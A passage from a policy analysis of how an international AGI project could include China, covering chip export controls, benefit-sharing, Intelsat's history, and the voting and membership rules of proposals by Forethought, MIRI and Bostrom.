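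O'Keefe suggests letting each country choose from a range of benefits that also includes cash, help adapting models to local needs, and computing capacity reserved for its use. He wants poorer countries to help design the agreement from the start. He warns that badly designed sharing could let a country break the agreement and keep the chips and weights it had received.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends offering outsiders useful AI applications to reduce their desire for frontier AI of their own. CNAS (2025) also supports building secure data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop either country from overtaking the United States in compute. A country may feel more ownership of a data centre on its soil than of a service from abroad, even if the data centre depends on American chips.

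### Would benefits be enough for China?

Modest benefits might satisfy countries that have no frontier programme to give up. China has one, and it would gain less from access. Suppose using the founders' best model is worth 100 a year to a country with no AI of its own, and China's own models already provide 85 of that. Access would then add only 15 for China. If China stopped developing its own models and later lost access, it could end up with less than it has now.

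The extra value would be larger if the founders reached AGI and moved far ahead. But China would then have more to fear from the founders' military use of AGI, and cheap access to a model would not protect China from that.

China has lost foreign help with a dangerous technology before. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised to give it a sample atomic bomb and the information needed to make one, but it broke the promise in June 1959 and recalled its experts the following year. China continued alone and named its first bomb "596" after the year and month of the Soviet refusal. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, under rules that let it keep its weapons.

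Other countries able to build nuclear weapons did accept the bargain. Miller thinks the threat of losing nuclear imports helps explain why Japan, Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan never acquired the weapons. But he calls these easy cases, because all four were allies or friends of the United States. Gartzke and Kroenig report evidence that a nuclear power's promise of protection makes countries less likely to develop their own weapons. So it matters whether a country feels safe without the technology, as well as whether it can build it. The United States protects Japan and South Korea, but no country could offer China comparable protection against the United States.

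China could also weaken the bargain with other countries. O'Keefe expects China to compete with his plan by offering technology with fewer conditions, and many Chinese models already have open weights. A poor country that could download one of these would have less reason to accept inspections in exchange for access to an American model. The nuclear bargain has a similar weakness. According to a Belfer Center summary of Miller's work, the United States has less power to enforce the rules as its share of the nuclear market falls.

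O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join, but he thinks that if China could make its own advanced chips, the agreement would be much weaker without China. China could then join as a supplier, as the Soviet Union joined the IAEA, and help set conditions for everyone else. That might slow the spread of dangerous AI to other countries, but it would not end the race between China and the United States unless both also accepted limits on their own development.

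### When access means dependence

Outsiders can object that if the founders can withdraw a benefit, they have power over the countries that receive it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends using chips as leverage to make deals with countries that have not taken sides between the United States and China. A government offered such a deal might see that leverage as a reason to build its own AI. Friendly governments also have reason to worry. Turkel points out in a commentary for the Hudson Institute that the Diffusion Rule's limits applied even to some NATO allies, and the Fable 5 shutdown also cut off allied countries.

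India had a similar experience with nuclear fuel. In 1963 the United States agreed to fuel two power reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, for 30 years. In 1978 Congress set conditions that India could not meet, because it accepted inspections at Tarapur but not at every other nuclear site it had. After a long dispute, France took over the supply in 1982. American officials could say that India's bomb test had changed the situation, but India had relied on a promise whose terms the United States revised halfway through.

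Suppliers have tried to make such promises more dependable. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) describes numerous proposals to guarantee fuel for countries that might otherwise make their own. In 2019 the IAEA opened a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. A country that follows the inspection rules can buy from it if politics interrupts its normal supply. The reserve holds only about enough fuel for one large reactor, but the supplier that cut the country off does not control it.

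An AGI project could create a similar reserve by giving an independent body the weights of an older model and a data centre to run it. If the founders cut off a country that had kept the rules, the body would let that country use the older model. Suppose access to the newest model is worth 10 a year to the country, and a modest programme of its own is worth 6. If there is a 10% chance each year that the founders will cut it off, causing a loss of 50, access is worth only 10 − 5 = 5 a year on average. That is less than 6, so the country keeps its own programme. If the reserve reduces the loss to 20, access is worth 10 − 2 = 8, and the country can rely on the project instead.

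The founders could also give up the power to cut countries off unilaterally. O'Keefe suggests that members of Chips for Peace formalise their export controls with procedures that restrain the strongest members. An independent panel could likewise decide whether a country had broken the rules before anyone withdrew its access to the benefits. But a panel that took months to decide would be dangerous if the country was using the model to prepare a cyberattack. The founders would probably insist on a right to suspend access in an emergency, and recipients would want the panel to review each suspension quickly.

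## Whether chip export controls can coexist with an invitation to China

The United States controls exports of advanced chips to keep China behind in AI, whereas an inclusive project would give China a share in the most advanced AI there is. Its founders would be inviting Chinese scientists to work with the same technology that American law tries to keep from them. The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), aims to undermine Chinese companies' ability to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". (The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

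The founders could invite China while the controls remained if they stated in the invitation when and how the controls would end. But China has already refused many of the American chips it could have had, so an offer of more chips may be worth less to it than the founders expect.

### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed weaker chips that fell just within the limits, and in October 2023 the government tightened the limits to cover those too. The new rules also covered chips sent to other countries for companies headquartered in China. They did not expressly cover renting, and Chinese companies appeared free to rent advanced chips in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

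American policy changed direction several times in 2025. In April the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier rules. In the summer it let them resume in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200.

The Commerce Department put the policy of allowing H200 chip sales to China into effect in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the conditions. Nvidia could send China no more than half as many chips as it sold to American customers for use in the United States. Laboratories in the United States had to test the chips first, and the government charged a 25% tariff on those that passed through the country.

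In July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then the United States had licensed more buyers, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, noted that the US and Chinese governments were still scrutinising the trade.

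Much of the delay came from China's side. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that China was approving imports one case at a time. American licences were thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* (Republic World) reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

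On 16 November the United States also restricted the rental of chips abroad. A data centre in another country now needs a licence to give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. A single Chinese company's H200 allowance is more than 130 times that. Chinese companies that had kept American chips abroad because Beijing blocked their import could now have trouble using them.

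The next day Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping H200s and similar chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the H200 was by then two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, and that the United States had never approved sales of Blackwell, the generation in between. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has since suggested China might get Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

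Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had accused the United States of having "abused export controls" and threatened countermeasures. At the end of November China introduced its own export controls on some advanced robots and their parts. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* expected these disputes to test the two countries' trade truce, which expires in January 2027.

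### Rules that would affect a joint project

A project with Chinese members would need exemptions from several American rules, even if all its data centres were outside China. The most obvious of these is the new rule on remote access, because a frontier training run uses far more than 750 chips. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a data centre needs a licence if someone uses it remotely to train or supply models for Chinese organisations. A project that trained its model in Japan could therefore need American permission to let China use it. The rule would probably not apply to a cluster inside the United States, because it concerns data centres abroad.

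Another set of rules covers what foreign staff may learn. If an American employer shows a Chinese citizen controlled technology, such as the design of an advanced chip, the law treats this as an export to China, even inside the United States. Most methods for training AI models are not on the control list, and in November the bureau removed the one entry for model weights, which it had never enforced, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports. American export law therefore restricts hardware much more tightly than know-how, although a project could not take back know-how once it had shared it.

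Foreign organisations on the Entity List need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology, usually including ordinary items. The list includes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke noted in The Wire China. The academy has hosted talks between Chinese and Western scientists on the dangers of AI, so it is one of the institutions most worth involving in a joint project. According to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026), the US Treasury has also imposed sanctions on some Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, which China denies.

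| Rule | What the project could not freely do | How the government could waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip licences | Send advanced chips to a site in China | Approve licences, or change the rule for the project |
| Remote access | Let Chinese members use a large data centre abroad, or give them a model trained there | Approve a licence case by case, or exempt the project |
| Technology shared with foreign nationals | Show Chinese staff how advanced chips work | License each person, or exempt project staff |
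| Entity List | Supply a listed Chinese laboratory | Approve licences, or remove the laboratory by a unanimous vote of the departments that run the list |
| Treasury sanctions | Pay or work with a sanctioned start-up | Issue a Treasury licence, or lift the sanctions |
| China's import approvals | Bring American chips into mainland China | China's government would have to approve them |

The president's officials could grant nearly all the exemptions from American export controls without a vote in Congress, whereas NASA cannot get an exemption from the Wolf Amendment so easily. But officials could withdraw the exemptions just as quickly, and Congress could write the restrictions into law.

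Even written guidance may not protect a project. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rules already barred companies from supplying chips abroad for Chinese customers to rent. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims contestable. A Chinese member would have good reason to want its access to computing capacity written into a treaty, with penalties if the United States withdrew it.

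### Leverage or grievance?

Supporters of the controls see them as something to bargain with. Chips are especially useful for this because, as Belfield argues, nobody can stockpile them for long. New generations arrive so quickly that a developer has to keep buying chips to stay at the frontier, so the supplier keeps its leverage. Chinese companies still want the chips. They have applied for H200s, rented other chips abroad, and struggled to meet growing demand for AI computing.

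Critics think the controls have mostly led China to do without American chips and made cooperation harder. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published before the H200 decision, argues that the controls have blocked progress towards international safety rules, which cannot work without China. It adds that China has retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals, and that fear of an American lead in AGI could push China to act against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made.

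The claim about safety talks is too strong. The two governments agreed on the Super Intelligence Dialogue in September 2026 while the controls were in force, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened them. But agreeing to talk is much easier than agreeing to build AGI together. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the understanding on military AI in an interview after that meeting and said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The American government evidently sees no conflict between the understanding and the restrictions, but Chinese officials might.

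The H200 sales are the best available test of how much China's government wants American chips. The government left about 600,000 of the chips in Hong Kong. If chips were strong leverage, it would probably have let its companies buy as many as they could.

Estimates of China's own chip output vary widely. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026. Each 910C has roughly four-fifths of an H200's peak speed. Even if Huawei met its target, the H200s waiting in Hong Kong would have more computing power than all the 910Cs it made that year. By giving up those chips, Beijing apparently accepted a serious shortage of compute to protect the market for Chinese chips.

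China's AI chip market has grown. James reported in August that Chinese chips had captured it and that Nvidia's H200 had arrived too late. Chinese chips may now be good enough for most customers, or customers may just have little choice. Chinese companies' interest in American chips suggests that Chinese chips still fall short in quality or supply.

China was already seeking self-reliance when it set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first controls. As with BeiDou, it had its own reasons to avoid depending on foreigners, and American policy then gave it more. The ban on the H20 and its reversal a few months later probably did particular damage, because they showed Chinese buyers that supplies could stop at any time.

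Beijing may also have been bargaining. It could let the chips in later, and refusing an older model might encourage Washington to offer Blackwell. The evidence shows that the Chinese government will turn down older chips, but not that it would refuse the newest ones if they came with a reliable promise of supply.

Finally, the controls affect China's access to hardware more than they affect the US lead in AI models. The Blueprint for middle powers put US AI compute at about five times China's in 2025, yet in 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind. Without the controls, the gap might have been smaller, or China might have taken the lead. But the founders of a joint project could not assume that withholding chips would leave China too weak to refuse their terms.

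### Four ways to combine controls with an invitation

The founders could keep the export controls and put all the project's computers outside China, relax them in return for restraint that inspectors could verify, replace them with a common regime, or drop them before talks began.

| Approach | Who must trust whom | What happens if talks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the controls and host all compute outside China | China must trust the hosts not to cut it off. The others must trust Chinese staff not to take methods home | China keeps what its staff learned but gets no chips |
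| Trade chips for verified restraint | The United States must trust the inspections. China must trust it to keep supplying chips | Shipments stop, but China keeps the chips it has received |
| Common chip regime | Everyone must trust the agency that certifies members | Members keep their tracking system and could return to national controls |
| Drop the controls first | The United States and its allies must trust China to respond with restraint | China keeps all the chips it has bought, and new controls affect only later sales |

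**Hosting all compute outside China** would require the smallest concession from Washington, because American chips would stay in countries it trusts. Beijing would have to concede a lot. Chinese scientists could work at the data centres or connect from home, but if China had given up its own frontier training, a host government could cut it off from the most advanced AI within hours.

A neutral host might worry China less. But Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, all plausible hosts, now need American licences to import advanced chips. In all six except the Emirates, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips without a licence if the supplier reports the shipments. These companies would still need a licence to give Chinese members large-scale access to the chips. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are also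 founding members of China's AI organisation, WAICO, which might make them more acceptable to Beijing but less acceptable to Washington.

Chips with "multiparty control", which Belfield describes for a different purpose, could help. They would start a training run only after every party had approved it with its own cryptographic key. This would give China a veto over new runs even in an American data centre, but the United States could also refuse approval, so China would not be guaranteed access. Nobody yet builds advanced AI chips this way.

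The United States and China could start trading chips for restraint in small steps. Suppose China agreed to stop training frontier models outside the project, and the United States released 50,000 chips after each successful quarterly inspection. If inspectors found a violation after a year, China would have received at most 200,000 chips. Both sides could then stop without having risked everything, although China would have lost a year of its own frontier training.

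The H200 sales did not test this bargain. The conditions that Financial Express lists protected American supplies, checked buyers and raised money, but none required China to limit its AI development or make any other concession on safety. China still turned down most of what the United States offered. A serious trade would probably need newer chips and a firmer commitment to supply them.

The United States could make the chips less dangerous by limiting how fast they connect to each other. The chips could still run models for hospitals or businesses, but would be hard to combine into a cluster for frontier training. Chips that need regular American permission to keep working would be safer still, but China would find them much less attractive because the United States could openly switch them off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "backdoors" that were only suspected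 in its H20 chip, and that Nvidia said did not exist.

**A common chip regime** would replace one country's decisions with shared rules. Belfield's version, the Secure Chips Agreement, borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries export nuclear material only if the buyer accepts inspections. Countries in his agreement would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states whose AI regulation an international agency had certified. The agreement would develop in four phases:

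- Suppliers give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its movements in a registry. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft, would be enough to start.
- Each holder becomes responsible for the chips in its care, and auditors make random checks.
- Manufacturers build in security features, such as a way to confirm a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a signal.
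- Members withhold advanced chips from states that the agency has not certified.

Under Belfield's proposed agreement, China could regain access to chips by meeting the agency's standards. He considers this less hostile than export controls that offer no way back. His argument was stronger in 2024, before the United States began to consider H200 sales case by case. The agreement would still be more predictable, because China would know what it had to do to get chips.

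Belfield's regime would not make China an equal partner. He expects the agency to start with American allies and leave China out, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the chip controls and the danger of espionage. He also calls a joint American-Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable". To combine his regime with an inclusive project, the founders would have to go further than he does and give China a say in setting the standards and deciding who meets them. Otherwise China would have to ask its rivals for a certificate, under a system that he admits could look as unfair as the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

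The regime would also have to include Chinese chips. Belfield relied on five places (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) controlling the supply, and thought China was years or decades from being able to supply itself. If Huawei can equip a large data centre by itself, a registry of American chips will not cover it. China would have to record its own production and let auditors into its factories, which would reveal how far its industry had progressed. China might agree only if it could inspect American chip supplies in return.

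Negotiating all this could take too long. The International Atomic Energy Agency had no standard agreement on inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after it opened. A registry could start much sooner, and Belfield points out that governments can build one without deciding whether to adopt the rest of his plan.

**Dropping the controls first** would show most clearly whether they were the real obstacle, because if they were, China should then become more willing to accept limits. But if China still refused, the United States would have given away its main bargaining tool. The H200 case is not encouraging, since Washington loosened one control and Beijing neither bought freely nor offered visible restraint in return. Beijing may have expected the loosening to be temporary. If so, removing all the controls would not convince it either, because the president could restore them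 the next day.

Trading chips in small steps fits this evidence best, perhaps while the project's own data centres stay outside China. It limits what each side can lose, and unlike the H200 sales, it would let China know what it must give in return for continued access. But Washington would probably have to offer chips close to the newest generation, and for now Trump is talking about selling Blackwell only once it is out of date. The economist Guo Shan, quoted by CNA, thinks Trump is also less able to keep his promises to Xi since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November.

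## Designs that start small and admit others later

China would depend less on one president's promise if the treaty that founded an AGI project also set out how China could join it. Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought named its plan after, did something similar. In 1964 a small group of countries agreed on interim rules that favoured the United States and promised to negotiate permanent ones open to many more countries, which they did within nine years. China joined more than four years later, but the Soviet Union stayed out until about the end of the Cold War.

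### How Intelsat began and opened up

American officials started Intelsat with a small group of countries because they were in a hurry. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that Congress voted in August 1962 to create a global satellite system, and that within a month the government had decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would use the UN to cause delay, and that most UN members would want one vote per country. The United States negotiated mainly with the Western Europeans, who bargained as a bloc, and insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The countries signed the agreement in August 1964, and Intelsat's first satellite was in orbit eight months later.

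Votes depended on how much each country was likely to use the system, judged by its international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1%. New members could hold no more than 17% between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion to make room, but the American share could never fall below 50.5%. (Other accounts put the opening share at 61%, which fits these rules better, because 83% of 61 is 50.6.)

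For 14 kinds of important decision, the United States needed support from other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches. If the other three countries supported the United States on those decisions, the Europeans could delay it but not stop it. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

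The Europeans accepted American control of Intelsat because they expected to be in a stronger position once the American lead in technology had shrunk. American negotiators expected this too, but they cared most about the early choices, especially which type of satellite to build. They wanted satellites that stay above one point on the equator, because these could serve poorer countries with simpler ground stations. Intelsat had already built that system by the time the members renegotiated.

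The interim agreement committed the United States to calling a conference on permanent terms, which had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. The conference first met in February 1969, and the new terms took effect four years later. They capped the American share of the votes at 40%, however much the United States used the system. They also created an assembly in which each country had one vote, and ended the American company COMSAT's role as manager after a transition lasting until 1979.

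### When China and the Soviet Union joined

The government in Beijing took over China's seat in the ITU in 1972, which made it eligible to join Intelsat, but Taiwan was already a member. Taiwan gave notice in September 1976 and left that December, according to a United Nations treaty record. China joined on 16 August 1977, according to the Dutch government's *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*. When it joined, Beijing declared Taiwan's earlier signatures "illegal and null and void", as the Dutch government's records show.

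The Soviet Union sent observers to the 1969 conference but founded Intersputnik two years later. Most of its long-distance traffic was domestic, so it had little need for a global system and could expect few votes in one, even after the American share fell to 40%. Some of its partners joined Intelsat much later: Czechoslovakia in 1992, Cuba in 2000 and North Korea in May 2001, the year Intelsat became a private company. Both China and Russia now belong to the intergovernmental body that remains (ITSO, 2026).

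Intelsat's open membership rule made it easy for rivals to join once they wanted to, but gave them little reason to want to. Improving relations with the United States in the 1970s had a lot to do with China's entry. China joined 13 years after Intelsat was founded, and that delay did not harm a telephone network. If China waited that long to join an AGI project, it might spend the time building AGI itself.

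### Intelsat for AGI

Under Forethought's plan, China and other countries could join the nine founders later if they bought shares and accepted the project's rules. All members would receive profits in proportion to their investment and could buy advanced chips. The project would hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI. To get well ahead of any competitor, it would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place.

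A member permitted to train its own model above the 10^27 FLOP threshold would also have to let the project verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The project could change the threshold as training methods improved.

Countries that stayed out could still be "in good standing" and receive some of the benefits. According to the plan's summary, they would only have to agree to stop training frontier models. The draft treaty is stricter. They must not have tried to train a model above the threshold without the project's permission, and must not have attacked its members. Read literally, the first condition could disqualify China for a training run it completed before the project existed.

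The plan has other protections against an American takeover besides the founders' emergency switches. Half the project's compute would be in founding countries other than the United States. If the technology allowed, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a piece, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Cryptographers can already do this with a key, using a method called secret sharing. They can turn a key into nine numbers such that any six are enough to calculate it, while five reveal nothing about it.

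Splitting the key among the founders would protect a stored copy of the model. But once six founders unlocked the model to run it, the country hosting the data centre would have a working copy on its territory, and the others would have to rely on their switches. China would have neither a switch nor a piece of the key, because the plan gives them only to founders.

### Counting the votes

Votes in the project would be proportional to shares. The United States would have 52%, and the other eight founders would have 15% between them. Countries in good standing would receive 10%, half of it divided equally and half according to population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages.

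The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote by itself. Members would need two-thirds of the vote for major decisions, which include choosing the company that builds AGI, limiting what the model spec may contain, releasing weights, amending the treaty and refusing a country that wants to join.

Together the nine founders have 67%, just over the 66.7% they need, so everyone else combined could not block them. But if the eight smaller founders had equal shares, each would hold just under 1.9%. If one of them refused to go along, the other founders would have only 65.1% and would need votes from outside the group.

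The balance changes if companies buy the open shares, because companies get no votes. If they bought all 23%, only 77 of every 100 shares would carry votes, and the United States would have 52/77, or about 67.5%, of the votes cast. It could then pass every major decision alone. The same would be true at the beginning, before anyone had bought the open shares, unless the founders counted them some other way.

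| Who holds the open 23% | US share of votes cast | All nine founders' share | Can the US pass major decisions alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other countries | 52% | 67% | No |
| Half countries, half companies | 58.8% | 75.7% | No |
| Companies only, or nobody yet | 67.5% | 87% | Yes |

The table assumes that the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, but the plan is unclear about this. If that 10% carries no votes, the United States could pass major decisions alone once companies held 12% of all shares.

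The plan's summary includes a rule that would prevent this by requiring at least two-thirds of the founders, or six out of nine, to also agree to any major decision. The draft treaty leaves the rule out. This is probably an oversight in what Forethought calls work in progress, but without the rule, the smaller founders could lose all their power over the most important decisions.

The most important vote for China would be the one on its own membership. Under the draft, a country that offers the money and accepts the rules gets in unless two-thirds vote to exclude it. The United States would need others to supply nearly 15% of the votes to keep China out if other countries held the open shares, but it could exclude China alone if companies held those shares and there were no founders' rule.

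Once China joined, it could have real influence. If it bought the entire 23%, it would need only about another 10.4% to block a major decision. The founders would probably not sell it the full 23%.

### Starting with the rivals

MIRI's draft treaty for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, starts with the United States and China, rivals that find it especially hard to cooperate. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, and other countries would join the agreement after them.

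MIRI starts with the United States and China because it thinks neither could usefully stop alone. It estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The two countries could use that time to recruit others, by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, or by threatening sanctions.

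Joining the agreement would not bring a seat on the Council. The Council decides by consensus, so either of the first two members could presumably keep a third out. Ordinary members could propose amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council could change the treaty without their consent. MIRI expects other powerful states to want seats and leaves the choice to negotiation. But each new seat would come with a veto, and the draft favours keeping the group small so that it can respond faster.

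A country such as India or Britain might resent this arrangement as much as China would resent joining a project run by American allies, but it would lose less by waiting to join. As long as the halt held, nobody would be getting closer to AGI, so a country that joined in the fifth year would not find that the others had already built it.

Before leaving, a member would have to give a year's notice and remove or disable every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. These conditions would protect the members who stay, but they could make a cautious government slow to join.

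MIRI suggests building up to the agreement in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and some chip tracking, then notify each other of large training runs and test ways of verifying limits. Other countries could adopt the same reporting forms as they joined. One possible condition for eventually lifting the halt is a cautious AI development project under global monitoring. The two rivals might therefore start with shared limits and develop AI together only after years of inspecting each other.

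### Joining by buying shares

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting anyone buy shares in the companies that develop AGI, so new participants could join without a vote by existing members. He would encourage rival governments to invest too, perhaps with a cap of 20% for any one country. Because this is fairly close to how the industry already works, governments could start without a treaty.

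Voting power would not be proportional to ownership. In Bostrom's example, class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares ten and class C shares 1,000. Anyone could buy class A, but only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could hold classes B and C. Suppose one share in every 100 were class C and the rest class A. An investor with 20% of the company, all in class A, would receive 20% of the profits but only 1.8% of the votes (20 of every 1,099). China could gain more influence by accepting the framework, without asking the other shareholders for admission.

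Foreign investors would still need assurance that the United States would not seize the company when it became valuable. Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres in several countries, and enough wealthy and powerful American shareholders to oppose a seizure. He also describes an emergency switch that no single country could misuse. Each participating country would regularly send the data centres a signed message, and the data centres would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to stop sending before the data centres shut down.

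Even so, an American company would pay most of its taxes in the United States and obey American law. The US government could stop it from selling its best models abroad, and could keep its controls on chips. Bostrom accepts that shares in such a company are not enough at present to make America's rivals give up their own programmes, but he hopes they might make rivals feel less urgency. Rivals might drop out of the race altogether if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk, or if an American company were so far ahead that competing was pointless.

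He also acknowledges that China might be more willing to close its own programmes for an intergovernmental project than for an American company, although he thinks both are unlikely. Pride could matter as well as money, since some governments may find a formal partnership more dignified than owning stock.

Investors could buy in late, but they would probably pay much more as AGI came closer. A government that hesitated could then afford only a small stake.

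### What would make the invitation believable

An invitation is worth more if the founders can't easily change its conditions. Intelsat's permanent agreement accepted any member of the ITU, so the founders did not have to judge whether each applicant deserved a place. An AGI project would need stricter tests, because membership would give a country more power. The founders could still write those tests down at the start, requiring each country to do no frontier training outside the project, give inspectors access, and pay for a stated number of shares. An independent panel could then decide whether a country had met them.

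China has seen entry conditions grow during negotiations. It applied to rejoin the world trade system in 1986 but did not get into the World Trade Organization until 2001. It had to make separate deals with dozens of members and accept some obligations that existing members did not have. The founders of an AGI project could reasonably say that they cannot know today what inspections they will need in five years. They could keep the right to add conditions but also apply every new one to themselves, which would discourage them from inventing obstacles.

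No single country should be able to block an applicant that has qualified. Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022 and waited almost two years, largely because Türkiye and Hungary delayed their approval. Under Forethought's two-thirds rule, one small founder could not hold up China's entry. But the same majority could amend the treaty and withdraw the invitation. To prevent that, the founders could require unanimity for any change to the terms of entry, while letting the panel decide whether to admit a qualified country.

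Setting dates for later steps also matters. Türkiye signed an agreement in 1963 that foresaw possible membership of what is now the European Union, and it is still not a member. Intelsat's founders did better because they had set a timetable for starting talks on permanent terms, although the talks took years and the interim rules continued in the meantime.

Such delays would be too long for an AGI project, which might reach AGI before China joined. Suppose the project had a 20% chance of reaching AGI each year. If China took one year to join, it would have an 80% chance of joining before AGI arrived. That chance would fall to 51% if joining took three years, and to about 5% if it took 13 years, as with Intelsat. A deadline tied to the project's progress would be safer than a calendar date. For example, the treaty could bar the project from starting its next, much larger training run until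 it had offered China membership on the published terms.

Under Forethought's draft, permanent arrangements could come as late as five years after AGI. By then the founders might no longer need China's cooperation. The draft also does not specify who would negotiate these arrangements.

Late members could also remain in a lower tier permanently. Forethought suggests giving founders full access to the technology and later members more limited access. This protects know-how but gives China less reason to close its own laboratories. Intelsat's permanent terms replaced the founders' special rules and applied to all members. An AGI treaty could likewise say when a late member would receive its own emergency switch, its piece of the key and a place in the founders' count. The founders could create China's piece of the key at the start and leave it with a neutral country, along with a block of shares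 at the original price.

China would still have to decide when to stop its own frontier training. If it stopped in order to qualify and then waited several years for a decision on its admission, it would fall further behind every month and could no longer threaten to compete, which was why the founders wanted it as a member. The treaty could avoid this by having the halt and the membership begin on the same day.

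The United States kept its promise to renegotiate Intelsat partly because its partners were catching up and could have built systems of their own. Forethought recognises that the United States may be less willing to make the same trade over AGI if it expects its dominance to grow. Chinese leaders would probably expect this too, so they could sensibly keep their own laboratories running until China had its switch and its piece of the key.
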